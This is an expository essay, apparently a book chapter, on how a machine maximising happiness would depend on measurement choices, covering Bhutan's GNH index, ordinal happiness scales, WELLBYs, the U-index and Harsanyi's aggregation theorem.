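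The two figures differ only because the line is in a different place. We can also use the published averages for each category to recalculate the whole index with the line in other places.

| Score needed to count as happy | Share happy, 2010 | Share happy, 2022 | Index, 2010 | Index, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 89.6% | 93.6% | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| 66% (official) | 40.9% | 48.1% | 0.74 | 0.78 |
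| 77% | 8.3% | 9.5% | 0.65 | 0.67 |

The share of happy people in Bhutan in 2022 could be anywhere from under a tenth to over nine-tenths, depending on where the line for counting someone as happy is drawn. Without knowing the line, readers can learn little from the share about how happy Bhutan is. The direction of change is more certain, because both the share and the index rose under all three lines.

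An earlier, stricter version of the index, published in 2008, required people to have enough in all 72 indicators, and nobody in Bhutan qualified.

The designers give three reasons for no longer requiring people to meet every indicator. Some indicators do not suit everyone, some answers are inaccurate, and people should be free to flourish in different ways. For example, an old man may be happy without much schooling if his family can read for him. These are good reasons for setting the line below 100 per cent, but they would support 60 or 75 per cent just as well as 66.

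The designers chose 66 per cent over 50 for a practical reason. Only a tenth of the population fell below 50 per cent in 2010, and the designers thought that setting the line there would leave everyone else without support from policy. That is a reasonable way to decide whom the government should help, but it is not evidence that people become happy at 66 per cent.

### What the weights compare

Like the headcount rule, the index can use ordinal answers, such as "good" or "fair" health, because it records only whether a person reaches each cutoff. But the scores also depend on the weights, which can't be derived from a ranking of answers. Sleeping enough adds 5.6 percentage points to a person's score, while being satisfied with life adds 3.7, so Carol's score rises if she starts to sleep enough but becomes dissatisfied with her life. Artisan skills and mental health add 3.3 points each. For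 someone at 64 per cent who lacks both, learning a traditional craft would have the same effect on the count as recovering from a mental illness.

The designers gave the domains equal weight because they considered them about equally important. Outside psychological wellbeing, they gave each subjective indicator only a tenth of its domain's weight, so subjective indicators make up about 17 per cent of the total. They worried that people's standards would change as roads, electricity and literacy spread, making answers hard to compare over time. Ura and colleagues accept that "the final choice of weights is arbitrary" and recommend treating each weight as a range.

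Using the same weights for everyone is also an interpersonal comparison. It assumes that two people with the same answers are equally happy, much as Chambers and Ye's rule assumes that people with the same goods are equally well off. Letting people miss 34 points loosens this assumption, but the allowance is the same for healthy and chronically ill people. The survey also credits each person interviewed with their household's income, assets and housing, even a wife whose husband controls all the money.

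### Tests of robustness

Ura and colleagues tested whether such choices affect comparisons between Bhutan's 20 districts. Raising the line from 66 per cent towards 100 per cent barely changed the order of the districts, with rank correlations of about 0.97 or higher.

Changing the weights mattered more. The researchers sorted the domains into three groups and gave each group in turn half of the total weight. When psychological wellbeing, culture and community vitality got half, the capital, Thimphu, fell from the top quarter of districts to the bottom quarter. Thimphu does well on education and living standards but badly on community vitality, so its rank depends on how much weight each domain gets.

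Ura and colleagues also tested whether the weights affect which indicators contribute most to people's shortfalls, since officials might use this to set priorities. One test found a statistically significant difference between the four sets of weights, which would normally suggest that the weights matter. They still treat the result as evidence of robustness, because they consider the difference weak and found nothing significant when they compared the sets in pairs. But the contribution of working hours to the total shortfall ranged from 6 to 14 per cent depending on the weights, which could easily change an official's priorities. The tests also don't show how much the national share of happy people would change with different weights.

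### Who decides what happiness is?

A citizen might object that the state should not decide whether she is happy. The indicators include spirituality (prayer and meditation), cultural participation (festivals), artisan skills, and Driglam Namzha, a traditional code of conduct. A person could enjoy her life without any of these, but if she falls short on all four, she loses about 12.6 points, more than a third of what she may miss and still count as happy.

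The designers' main reply is that no single indicator is compulsory. They give the example of atheists, who may not pray or meditate but can still reach the line. In a foreword to Ura, Alkire and colleagues' *GNH 2022* (2023), James Foster, one of the method's inventors, also praises the index for accommodating the different ways people flourish. The designers consulted communities about the cutoffs. They call the index an experiment and invite Bhutanese people to debate whether it matches their own understanding of happiness.

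This answers the complaint that the index prescribes one way of life, but people still cannot override its classification by judging themselves happy. Someone who is delighted with her life and has enough in every other part of psychological wellbeing gets only 11 points for it, and needs another 55 from elsewhere to be counted as happy. Ura, Alkire and Zangmo (2012), in *GNH and GNH Index*, report an average subjective wellbeing score of 6.06 for 2010, which they say suggests a "very good level of happiness". Yet the index classed 59 per cent of the same population as not yet happy.

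The index's designers would say that Bhutan means something else by happiness. In 2009 its prime minister, Jigmi Thinley, distinguished happiness from passing good moods and said that true happiness "cannot exist while others suffer". The index includes donations and community relationships, but it scores each person separately, so someone can be deeply happy by its standard while her neighbour is miserable.

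Ura and colleagues also considered publishing people's levels of sufficiency without calling anyone happy. They thought this would be harder to explain and might seem to respect diversity less. It might also have made improving the happiest person's life as important as improving the least happy person's. But it would have largely avoided the objection, because the government would have reported what people have and left them to judge whether they were happy.

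### Screening policies

Since 2008, officials in Bhutan have used a screening tool to assess a proposed policy's likely effects against a selected list of GNH indicators. A road might raise incomes, for example, but officials can also ask how it would affect the community and the environment. The tool requires them to consider effects that an economic forecast might leave out. They don't have to predict how many people would cross the index's threshold for happiness, and Bhutan does not choose policies simply by calculating which one would raise the index most.

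Planners also built GNH indicators into the goals of Bhutan's twelfth five-year plan. In 2023, according to OPHI, the country was still at an early stage of using the index to decide how much money each area receives. Ura and colleagues had warned in 2012 that the index was not enough to guide policy and that officials also needed detailed studies of individual programmes and local conditions.

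## Happiness surveys and what survives when the scale is stretched

Bhutan's index leaves out people's answers to the question "How happy am I?". Many researchers rely on such answers, turning them into numbers and averaging them. A designer could build a machine to maximise that average, but someone first has to decide how many points each answer is worth.

### Two groups and three scorings

Suppose a survey offers three answers: 1 for "not too happy", 2 for "pretty happy" and 3 for "very happy". Everyone in group A answers 2. In group B, half answer 1 and half answer 3. Assume for now that everyone means the same thing by each answer.

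| Points for the three answers | Average in A | Average in B | Higher average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 2 | Tie |
| 1, 2, 4 | 2 | 2.5 | B |
| 1, 2, 2.5 | 2 | 1.75 | A |

All three scorings keep the answers in the same order. They differ only in whether the step from "pretty happy" to "very happy" is as large as the step below it, twice as large or half as large. The answers don't show which scoring is right.

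Counting the people who answer at or above some line avoids the choice of scoring. Under any scoring, the share answering at least 2 is 100 per cent in A and 50 per cent in B, and the share answering 3 is zero in A and 50 per cent in B. A does better on the first count and B on the second, so the designer still has to choose where to draw the line.

These choices are closely related because a group's average can be calculated from the same counts. It equals the points for the lowest answer, plus the extra points for answering 2 rather than 1 times the share answering at least 2, plus the extra points for answering 3 rather than 2 times the share answering 3. With points of 1, 2 and 4, group B gets 1 + (1 × 0.5) + (2 × 0.5) = 2.5. The choice of points therefore sets how much weight each line gets, and a headcount gives all the weight to one line.

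If both counts had favoured the same group, that group would have had the higher average under every scoring. *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?* (Kaiser and Vendrik, 2020) proves this for any number of answer options. Rescoring can reverse a result only if the counts favour one group at some lines and the other group at others.

### Happiness hidden behind the answers

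In *The sad truth about happiness scales*, Bond and Lang (2019) argue that averages are less secure than this suggests. In their model, each person's happiness lies on a continuous scale that researchers cannot observe. Two cutoffs divide the scale into three ranges, and people report only which range they are in. One "very happy" person may be just above the top cutoff and another far above it. Rescoring the answers gives both people the same new score, but stretching the hidden scale can move them further apart.

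Suppose the cutoffs are at 0 and 1, and we know nothing about where people are within each range. We can be sure that group A's average is at least as high as group B's only if three conditions hold. A must have nobody who gave the lowest answer, because that person could be unhappy enough to pull A's average below B's. B must have nobody who gave the highest answer, because that person could be happy enough to pull B's average above A's. The share of A that is "very happy" must also be at least as large as the share of B that is "pretty happy".

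The third condition comes from comparing A's lowest possible average with B's highest. If 60 per cent of A are "very happy" and the rest "pretty happy", A's average is at least 0.6, since at worst the first group are all at 1 and the others at 0. If 50 per cent of B are "pretty happy" and the rest "not too happy", B's average is at most 0.5.

Real groups almost never meet these conditions. In their online appendix, Bond and Lang (2018) tested nine well-known findings from happiness research and could not confirm any of them without further assumptions. When they compared 59 countries, Malaysia was the only one where no respondent chose "not at all happy". The conditions are so strict partly because the model puts no floor or ceiling on happiness. Dolores's fixed minimum and maximum would not remove the problem, because they limit what people can report, not what they feel.

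Researchers often get round this by assuming that happiness in each group follows a normal distribution, the symmetrical bell curve. The shares giving each answer then determine the curve's average and spread. In a slide presentation of their argument, Bond and Lang (2015) give an example in which 55 per cent of each group are "not too happy". In group A, 25 per cent are "pretty happy" and 20 per cent "very happy", compared with 30 and 15 per cent in group B. A's share above each cutoff between answers is at least as large as B's, yet its fitted average is lower, at −0.18 against −0.14 for B. Fitting A's larger share at the top requires a wider curve, which also puts more people at very low levels of happiness.

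Even if the bell curves are correct for some scale of happiness, another scale may rank the groups differently. Suppose we replace each level h with e raised to the power ch, where c is a positive number. This keeps everyone in the same order but stretches the top of the scale more than the bottom, and a larger c stretches it more. A group with average μ and standard deviation σ now has an average of e raised to the power cμ + c²σ²/2. Spread now raises the average, so a group with a lower original average can overtake one with a higher average if its happiness is more spread out. The two are level when

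c = 2(μ₁ − μ₂) / (σ₂² − σ₁²),

where group 1 has the higher average and group 2 the wider spread. If the group with the higher average also has the wider spread, stretching the bottom of the scale can reverse the order instead. Only groups with exactly equal spreads are safe from both.

### Nine findings put to the test

One of the nine findings came from Moving to Opportunity, an American experiment with families in public housing in very poor areas. A lottery gave some of them a voucher to rent a home in an area with a poverty rate below 10 per cent. Among those who would use a voucher if they got one, about 83 per cent of the voucher group were at least "pretty happy", compared with 71 per cent of the control group. About 26 per cent of the voucher group and 24 per cent of the control group were "very happy".

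Both counts favour the voucher group, so no rescoring of the three answers could put the control group ahead. But Bond and Lang could still reverse the order by stretching the hidden scale. With cutoffs at 0 and 1, the fitted averages are 0.60 for the voucher group and 0.44 for the control group, with standard deviations of 0.63 and 0.79. The control group catches up when c is about 1.33. The reversed order would be correct if moving helped most people but a few had been extremely happy in their old neighbourhoods and lost something they could not replace. The survey cannot rule this out, because it has no answer above "very happy".

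In the same model, the two groups' curves cross at 1.20, so a headcount using a line above that point would favour the control group. The headcounts agree only at the lines the survey offered.

Bond and Lang judged how extreme such stretches are by comparing the resulting distributions of happiness with those of American income and wealth. A few very rich people raise the averages so much that 74 per cent of people have less than the average income and 80 per cent have less than the average wealth.

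| Finding, assuming bell curves | End of the scale to stretch | How lopsided happiness must be to reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Married men are happier than single men | Top | Less than US income |
| The voucher group is happier than the control group | Top | Slightly less than US income |
| American happiness falls slightly as national income rises | Bottom | Much less than US income |
| Married people living with children are less happy than those without | Bottom | About as much as US wealth |
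| Disabled people are less happy than others | Top | Much more than US wealth |
| Married women are happier than single women | Bottom | Far more than US wealth |

Country rankings changed even more. Nigeria came first of the 59 countries when Bond and Lang stretched the top of the scale until happiness was as lopsided as American wealth, and last when they stretched the bottom by the same amount.

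Stretching the scale can also change the size of an effect without changing its direction. When happiness was assumed to follow bell curves, an extra percentage point of unemployment lowered average happiness 1.73 times as much as an extra point of inflation. Slightly stretching the top of the scale made the two equally bad, while stretching the bottom raised the ratio to about 2.1. People who lose their jobs are probably often near the bottom, so stretching the top gives their losses less weight and stretching the bottom gives them more.

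Bond and Lang conclude that plausible stretches of the scale reverse or eliminate nearly all the major results. The exceptions are the last two rows of the table. "Eliminate" includes cases where a stretch only makes a result inconclusive. For example, other researchers had found that American women's happiness fell relative to men's between 1972 and 2006. A mild stretch of the bottom of the scale made that trend indistinguishable from no change, but only a very extreme stretch reversed it.

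### How much stretching is plausible?

A possible reversal matters less if it requires people to use the scale very strangely. Kaiser and Vendrik re-examined the finding that Americans did not become happier as national income rose. The shares of "very happy" and "not too happy" people both fell, and the first fell 2.11 times as fast. Average happiness therefore rose only if the step from "not too happy" to "pretty happy" was more than 2.11 times the step from "pretty happy" to "very happy". They say such a ratio may be plausible, but no rescoring produced a statistically significant rise.

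Bond and Lang found such a rise because they allowed happiness to vary among people who give the same answer. Kaiser and Vendrik call reversals of this kind highly speculative when rescoring the answers cannot produce them, because the data do not show how such people differ. But the data don't show that they are equally happy either. Some surveys have measured life satisfaction both in separate categories and on a continuous scale. *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (Kaiser and Lepinteur, 2025) reports that the two gave nearly identical results, which suggests that differences within categories matter little in practice. This is less reassuring about a survey with only three possible answers.

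Kaiser and Lepinteur also measured how far people depart from equal steps. They express each step as a share of the whole scale, calculate the standard deviation of the steps, and divide it by its largest possible value. The result is 0 if all the steps are equal and 1 if a single step covers the whole scale. With three possible answers, it is the difference between the two steps, so points of 1, 2 and 4 give 2/3 − 1/3, or about 0.33. The steps that would reverse the American income finding give about 0.36. A headcount scores 1, because it gives everyone below the line the same number and everyone else a higher one, but a designer who counts people need not believe that happiness jumps at the line.

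In April 2026 Kaiser and Lepinteur asked 1,127 people in the United States and Britain how satisfied they were with their lives on a scale from 0 to 10. Participants then moved sliders along a line to show how far apart they had taken the eleven answers to be. The sliders started in random positions so that people who made little effort would not appear to use equal steps. Among the 883 who passed two checks of attention and understanding, the average departure from equal steps was 0.174, after a correction for people who had moved the sliders too little. Very few people had a departure above 0.5, and about 36 per cent said they had intended equal steps.

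A slider records how people think they used the scale, which may not match how they actually used it. Kaiser and Lepinteur therefore also asked people to rate their own height from 0 to 10 and then report it in ordinary units. The average real height at each rating showed how large the steps were, and the departure from equal steps was about 0.14. The departure for weight was higher in one survey, at 0.235. These tests support roughly equal steps for physical quantities such as height and weight. They bear on happiness only if people rate their feelings in the same way.

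A 2022 study by Caspar Kaiser and Andrew Oswald, cited by Kaiser and Lepinteur, found that people's satisfaction with areas of life such as their jobs and housing predicts whether they later leave them, and that the relationship is nearly a straight line. A one-point fall in job satisfaction therefore raises the chance of quitting by about the same amount anywhere on the scale. This shows that the ratings carry real information about people's lives. But it shows that each point is an equal step in feeling only if the chance of quitting also rises in equal steps with unhappiness, which the study could not check without a separate measure of unhappiness.

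To see how much these departures matter, Kaiser and Lepinteur recalculated 28,522 estimates from 73 papers in leading economics journals. Each estimate describes how reported wellbeing varies with something else, such as income or a new policy. They could reverse the direction of about 60 per cent of the estimates if they allowed any scoring that kept the answers in order, and about 25 per cent if they allowed only departures of the average size found in their experiments. These are worst cases, because an estimate counts as reversed if even one permitted scoring reverses it. Among the papers' main results, plausible scorings reversed almost none that were statistically significant by the usual standard.

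That helps someone who wants to know whether unemployment makes people less satisfied. A machine that maximises the average also needs an estimate of how much harm unemployment does compared with low income, because it may have to choose between creating jobs and giving people money. Kaiser and Lepinteur found that such trade-offs could change substantially even under plausible scorings.

### Using the median

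The designer could replace the average with the median, the answer of the middle person when everyone is ranked from least to most happy. Kaiser and Lepinteur note that stretching the scale does not change which group has the higher median, since the same person stays in the middle. The median is also closely related to a headcount, because it is the highest level of happiness that at least half the people reach.

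The median works poorly when a survey offers only a few possible answers. In Moving to Opportunity, the median answer was "pretty happy" in both groups. Researchers can estimate where the middle person falls within that answer, but they again have to assume how happiness is distributed, which the survey does not measure. If happiness follows a bell curve in each group, the voucher group has the higher median, at 0.60 compared with 0.44, and no stretching of the scale can reverse this.

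A machine that maximised the median would have little reason to help the unhappiest people. If five people were all at 6, it would prefer a future in which two fell to 0 and three rose to 7, because that would raise the median from 6 to 7.

### When the same answer means different things

The discussion so far has assumed that everyone uses the same cutoffs. Bond and Lang tested this assumption wherever a survey had at least four possible answers and rejected it every time. In British data with seven possible answers, disabled people seemed to need less satisfaction than others to choose the top answer. The estimated cutoff was 6.74 for them and 7.73 for others, on a scale that set the lowest two cutoffs at 0 and 1. Surveys may therefore overestimate how far people adapt to disability, because some disabled people may have lowered their standards without feeling better.

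The tests assume that a bell curve, or a stretched version of one, describes each group's happiness. If that is wrong, an apparent difference in standards may be a difference in the shape of the curves. But it would be surprising if people everywhere used the same standard. In the comparison of countries, people in Qatar seemed to set the second-highest standard for calling themselves "very happy", while three of the five countries that ranked highest when happiness was assumed to follow a bell curve were among the ten with the lowest standards.

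A machine that accepts each person's own standard of happiness will favour the people with the lowest standards, so counting happy people does not solve this problem. Asking everyone to use equal steps does not help either, because Ben can space his answers evenly and still say 6 when Ann, who feels the same, would say 8.

### The WELLBY and the price of a point

A WELLBY, short for "wellbeing-adjusted life year", is one point of reported life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10, for one person for one year. The UK Treasury's 2021 guidance on wellbeing recommends valuing it at £13,000 in 2019 prices, within a range from £10,000 to £16,000. A programme that raises the satisfaction of 1,000 people by an average of 0.2 points for two years produces 400 WELLBYs, worth £5.2 million.

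The guidance supplements the Green Book, the Treasury's manual for assessing public spending. It gives officials a way to include effects on wellbeing alongside other costs and benefits but does not tell them to maximise WELLBYs. In the June 2026 version of their paper, Kaiser and Lepinteur still cite the 2021 Green Book as an example of how wellbeing scales inform policy.

Adding WELLBYs treats every step on the scale as equally valuable. But as Fabian et al. (2024) explain, we cannot tell from ratings alone whether the difference between 3 and 4 is as large as the difference between 5 and 6. Suppose that, for one year, one scheme would raise 100 people from 3 to 4 and another would raise 120 people from 7 to 8. The first produces 100 WELLBYs and the second 120. But if each step below 5 is 1.5 times as large as each step above it, the first scheme does more good, equivalent to 150 of the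 smaller steps compared with 120.

Very little stretching is needed to reverse this choice. On Kaiser and Lepinteur's measure, those steps depart from equality by only about 0.07, less than half the average they found. Their participants did not all stretch the scale in the same places, so some of the errors may cancel when a policy affects many people. A machine choosing between close alternatives could still easily pick the wrong one.

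A designer might respond by giving steps at the bottom of the scale more weight, for either of two reasons. The designer might think that a step from 2 to 3 is a larger change in satisfaction than a step from 8 to 9, which is a claim about how people use the scale. Or the designer might think that the steps are equally large but that helping miserable people matters more, which is a moral view. Both can lead to the same weights, but evidence from sliders is relevant only to the first.

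The WELLBY also gives Ann's points the same value as Ben's. Robbins wanted economists to declare this equal treatment as an assumption, and the Treasury's price does not show that a point represents the same amount of satisfaction for Ann and Ben.

### Counting unpleasant time

In 2006, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Alan Krueger proposed a measure that avoids adding up points of happiness. Their U-index (U for "unpleasant") is the share of time people spend in an unpleasant state. A person divides the previous day into episodes, such as commuting or having lunch, and rates how strongly she felt various emotions during each. An episode counts as unpleasant if her strongest feeling was negative.

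Suppose Ann was awake for 16 hours and reports these feelings for two of her episodes.

| Episode | Length | Happy | Tired | Worried | Counts as unpleasant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commuting | 4 hours | 2 | 3 | 4 | Yes |
| Lunch with a friend | 1 hour | 5 | 2 | 1 | No |

If the rest of Ann's day was pleasant, her U-index is 4/16, or 25 per cent. Squaring all her ratings would change those for the commute to 4, 9 and 16, but worry would still be her strongest feeling, so her index would not change. The same is true of any other stretch that keeps her ratings in order. Ben can use much lower numbers than Ann for everything without affecting his index, so we don't need to know whether his 3 is the same as her 5.

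The index requires Ann to use the same scale for different feelings. If she reports happiness cautiously but worry freely, the commute may count as unpleasant even though she was more happy than worried. The index also compares people in one respect, by counting an unpleasant hour the same whoever has it. Hours are a natural unit and easy to add, but the designer still has to decide that Ann's hour and Ben's deserve equal weight.

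The U-index is in effect a headcount of moments, with the threshold set where unpleasant feelings begin to outweigh pleasant ones. It gives an hour of mild boredom the same weight as an hour of agony. A machine that minimised it would let one person suffer terribly for an hour to spare two others an hour of slight irritation. It would also ignore any increase in happiness during time that was already pleasant. Like a machine that maximised the headcount of happy people, it would favour easy improvements near the threshold, such as cheering up a bored commuter just enough for pleasure to outweigh boredom.

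The index also leaves out what people think of their lives as a whole. Someone training for a difficult profession may spend many hours tired and anxious but be very satisfied with where her life is going. If the machine persuaded her to give up and spend her days watching comedies, her U-index might fall to zero, but she might also report lower life satisfaction than before.

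## A counting machine that has to choose between gambles

The headcount rule ranks outcomes by how many people are happy in them. But a machine rarely knows exactly which outcome its action will produce, so it has to rank gambles, and a ranking of outcomes doesn't determine a ranking of gambles.

### Three machines that count differently under risk

Suppose a town has 1,001 people. A machine can make 500 of them happy for certain, or take a gamble with an even chance of making all 1,001 happy or none. The expected count, or probability-weighted average number of happy people, is 500 for the safe plan and 500.5 for the gamble, so a machine that maximises the expected count takes the gamble.

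Another machine might maximise the expected square root of the count. The square root of 500 is about 22.4, while the gamble gives half the square root of 1,001, or about 15.8, so this machine chooses the safe plan. It would do so even if the safe plan made only 251 people happy. A third machine, which maximises the expected square of the count, would take the gamble even if the safe plan made 707 people happy.

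All three machines prefer 501 happy people to 500. Without uncertainty, they would always make the same choices, and Dolores's phrase "a machine that maximizes the number of happy people" would fit all three equally well. The designer still has to choose between them.

If the machine's preferences between gambles meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions, they determine its own cardinal utility for each possible number of happy people, though the zero and unit of the scale can be chosen freely. "Utility" is then more than shorthand for the machine's target. Nisan's objection doesn't apply to this utility, because the machine doesn't have to add it to anyone else's.

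The expected count lets the machine consider people one at a time, because it equals the sum of each person's probability of being happy, even if their fates are linked. In the gamble, 1,001 people each have a probability of 0.5, which gives 500.5. Tossing a separate coin for each person would give the same expected count, but the square-root machine would value the two gambles very differently. With separate coins, about half the town would almost certainly be happy, and the expected square root would be about 22.37, just enough to beat the safe plan.

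Each resident has an even chance of being happy either way, so people who care only about their own happiness have no reason to prefer separate coins. A designer might still choose the square-root machine because they think a town where everyone is miserable is more than twice as bad as one where half the people are.

### Exploiting a machine

The designer might not want the machine to maximise expected utility. One argument that it should is that other agents could otherwise exploit it. Suppose it prefers the library to the park, the pool to the library, and the park to the pool, a cycle that normalising two options at a time produced earlier. If it starts with the park, someone can charge it a pound to swap the park for the library, another to swap the library for the pool, and a third to swap the pool for the park, leaving it with the park again and three pounds less.

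In a summary of the philosopher Adam Bales's paper *Will AI avoid exploitation?*, Harris divides the argument into three claims: AI will avoid exploitation, avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility, and we can predict what an agent that maximises expected utility will do. Bales argues that all three are false.

The second claim has trouble with continuity, the condition that no outcome is so bad that avoiding even the smallest chance of it outweighs any benefit. Imagine a cautious machine that compares plans by the lowest count each could produce. It would rather make 1,000 people happy for certain than make all 1,001 happy with a one-in-a-billion risk of making nobody happy. It would choose the same way if the risk were one in a trillion. This may be foolish, but it isn't a guaranteed loss like the three pounds, because the machine has removed a real risk.

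The other two claims are also open to doubt. A machine with cyclic preferences loses money only if someone offers it the right trades, so engineers may never have a reason to remove the weakness. We also learn little from knowing that a machine maximises expected utility unless we know which utility. The machines that use the count, its square root and its square all maximise expected utility, yet they make different choices about the town. Even if the exploitation argument worked, the designer could still choose any of the three.

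### A gamble that nobody wants

Suppose a person counts as happy at level 5 or above, and a machine can give each of 1,000 people either level 4.9 for certain or a 40 per cent chance of level 5 and a 60 per cent chance of level 0. The expected number of happy people is zero under the safe plan and 400 under the gamble. If people value levels in proportion to their size, the safe plan is worth 4.9 to each of them and the gamble only 2, so everyone would prefer the safe plan. The machine still chooses the gamble, because it maximises the expected count.

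People would have to be extremely risk-seeking to prefer the gamble the machine chooses. If someone's utility were her level raised to some power, that power would have to be above 45 for her to prefer it.

Making the machine more cautious about counts doesn't help. The square-root machine still gambles, because the safe plan is certain to make nobody happy. Both machines treat each person as if her utility were 0 below the line and 1 at or above it, so they take reckless risks with people just below the line and are too cautious with people just above it. For example, the machine that maximises the expected count chooses to keep everyone at 5 over giving each person a 99 per cent chance of 10 and a 1 per cent chance of 4.9.

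### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi's 1955 theorem constrains any machine that maximises expected utility and never overrides unanimous preferences. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states the theorem for a fixed population, with three premises. The first is that the ranking of gambles for each person meets the conditions of expected utility theory. The second is that the overall ranking, which here is the machine's, meets them too. The third, called ex ante Pareto, is that if one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, the machine must rank it at least as high, and strictly higher if it is also better for someone. "Ex ante" means that the premise applies to people's prospects before anyone knows how the gamble will turn out.

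It follows that the machine must maximise a sum of everyone's von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, each multiplied by some positive weight.

An example with two people shows why. Ann and Ben might each get a theatre ticket, and each cares only about their own, which is worth 1 to them. Suppose the machine assigns 0 to neither getting a ticket, 2 to Ann alone getting one, and 3 to Ben alone getting one. It could toss a coin to decide between giving out both tickets and giving out none, or between giving a ticket to Ann alone and giving one to Ben alone. Either way, Ann and Ben each have an even chance of a ticket, so both are indifferent between the two coin tosses, and the machine must be too. The second toss has an expected utility of (2 + 3)/2 = 2.5 for the machine. The first must have the same, so the machine has to value both people getting tickets at 5, the sum of 2 and 3.

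The general proof extends this idea. If two gambles give each person the same expected utility, nobody prefers one to the other, so the machine must value them equally. Its valuation can therefore depend only on the list of people's expected utilities. Tossing a coin between two gambles averages their lists, and it must also average the machine's valuations, because the machine maximises expected utility. The same holds for any other odds, and the only functions that preserve these averages are weighted sums, plus perhaps a constant. Anyone whose interests can vary separately from other people's must have a positive weight, because the machine must value a gain to one person that leaves nobody worse off.

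The theorem would settle the choice between counting machines if people cared only about reaching the line. Each person's utility would be 1 at or above the line and 0 below it, so the machine would have to add up their probabilities of being happy. With equal weights, this gives the expected count. The square-root machine would violate ex ante Pareto, because its ranking of gambles would depend on whether one coin or many decided who was happy. But most people care about more than which side of the line they are on, and the expected count then violates ex ante Pareto too, as the gamble with 4.9 and 5 showed.

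The LessWrong post *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies the theorem to friendly AI. CEV, or "coherent extrapolated volition", is a proposal for an AI that does what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. According to the post, an AI that uses any alternative to adding people's utilities can make a choice that is bad for everyone.

Its version of the theorem assumes only that the machine follows any strict preference everyone shares, and that there are two options, X and Y, such that everyone strictly prefers X to Y. Suppose everyone is indifferent between A and B but the machine prefers B. We can combine A with a small chance of X, and B with the same small chance of Y. Everyone now prefers the combination of A and X. But if the chance is small enough, the machine still prefers the combination of B and Y, which violates the first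 assumption. So the machine must be indifferent whenever everyone is, which is the premise Harsanyi used.

### Rejecting a premise

The post concludes that a designer should not add a separate term for equality to the machine's utility. A commenter replies that someone who dislikes a theorem's conclusion can simply say which premise she rejects.

Another commenter gave a reason to reject the premise that the machine maximises expected utility. Suppose one agent wants the universe turned into paperclips and another wants it turned into staples. If they fought, each would have a 30 per cent chance of winning. To leave neither worse off than a fight would, an AI has to toss a coin, because choosing either outcome outright would leave one agent with no chance. But an expected utility maximiser never prefers a coin toss to both of its possible results, because the toss's expected utility is an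 average of their utilities and cannot exceed the larger one.

In the discussion, someone suggested flipping a coin to decide which of the two utility functions to build into the AI. The AI would then maximise expected utility, and both agents would get their even chance. The commenter replied that the arrangement's fairness would come from the coin, not the AI.

One can also reject ex ante Pareto. Greaves mentions the view that individuals are sovereign over their tastes, but that their beliefs about facts deserve less deference. Suppose Ann and Ben both want to stake their savings on a chess match against each other because each is nearly certain of winning. They agree to bet only because at least one of them is badly mistaken. The machine could instead consider what people would want if they knew the probabilities as well as it did, as suggested in the LessWrong post. This makes the premise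 more plausible, but also lets the machine overrule a preference that everyone actually has.

### Whose utility gets how much weight?

Someone who accepts all three premises still has to choose the weights. In the earlier choice between Ann's plan A and Ben's plan B, a machine with equal weights picks A and one that doubles Ben's weight picks B, and both satisfy every premise. Doubling Ben's numbers and halving his weight would leave every choice the same, so his weight means nothing until someone fixes the unit of his utility. Greaves accepts that Harsanyi established at most a weighted form of utilitarianism, which does not answer Nisan's objection.

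The weights could even change when people's preferences do. Brandl and Brandt (2017), in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, point out that Harsanyi's theorem applies to only one set of preferences at a time. If Ann developed a taste for opera, the theorem would allow the machine to give her a smaller weight than before.

For any one set of preferences, however, each person's weight must stay the same across all subjects. A commenter on the LessWrong post imagined that Alice values a cure for prostate cancer at 10 and a cure for breast cancer at 15, while Bob values them at 100 and 150. If the machine doubled Alice's weight on breast cancer and Bob's on prostate cancer, because these diseases mostly affect women and men respectively, the prostate cancer cure would score 10 + 200 = 210 and the breast cancer cure 30 + 150 = 180. The machine would choose the prostate cancer cure, although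 Alice and Bob both prefer the breast cancer cure.

### Does the sum measure well-being?

Amartya Sen and the economist John Weymark objected that Harsanyi's theorem is about von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, which may not measure well-being. Suppose well-being can be measured independently, and everyone's von Neumann–Morgenstern utility is its square root. Everyone would then be indifferent between a well-being level of 4 for certain and an even chance of 16 or 0, since both have an expected utility of 2.

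Compare an outcome where Ann is at 9 and Ben is at 1 with one where both are at 4. Total well-being is 10 in the first and 8 in the second. But the square roots add up to 4 in both, so with equal weights the machine must be indifferent. It gives priority to gains for people who are worse off. Utilitarians say that we should add up well-being itself, and Sen and Weymark argued that Harsanyi had given no reason to identify well-being with the numbers in his theorem.

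Greaves replies that the objection assumes a precise scale of well-being that may never have existed. She compares it to asking whether a cubic package that is twice as big needs a doorway twice as wide. It does if "twice as big" means twice the side length, but not if it means twice the volume. Ordinary usage settles which of two cubes is bigger, but not what "twice as big" means. She tentatively concludes that early utilitarians likewise used "well-being" without settling how large one improvement was compared with another. Harsanyi could then make the word more precise by choosing the von Neumann–Morgenstern scale, much as some physicists chose one of two meanings for "mass" after Einstein.

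Other scales could count the distinguishable steps of happiness between two states, as Edgeworth and Ng did, or use some physical quantity in the brain. Greaves thinks the scale based on gambles has the advantage of reflecting how much a change matters to the person's good. There might be many more steps between two high levels of happiness than between two low ones, even if the difference is no more important.

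Greaves's reply defends Harsanyi well against the charge of changing the subject, but it is less help to a designer whose machine already measures happiness on a scale from 0 to 10. Whatever "well-being" means, adding the levels and adding their square roots lead to different choices, and the designer has to pick one. Greaves also sets aside comparisons between people. Her argument is about how the sizes of one person's gains compare with each other.

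### Combining preferences without expected utility

In another argument, Harsanyi imagined an impartial observer who has an equal chance of being anyone in society. If the observer maximises expected utility, he will rank outcomes by people's average utility. This gives everyone equal weight, but the observer has to compare being Ann in one outcome with being Ben in another. The philosopher John Rawls thought that people choosing without knowing their place in society would protect the worst-off person instead.

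The idea of an equal chance of being anyone also works without expected utility. In *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility* (2020), David McCarthy, Kalle Mikkola and Teruji Thomas start with a single ranking of the gambles a person might face, and use it for everyone. They require the machine to follow this ranking when everyone faces the same gamble, to be indifferent between two plans if each person's gamble is the same under both, and to treat people alike. For a fixed population, the machine must then judge each plan as though it gave one person an equal chance of being anyone affected.

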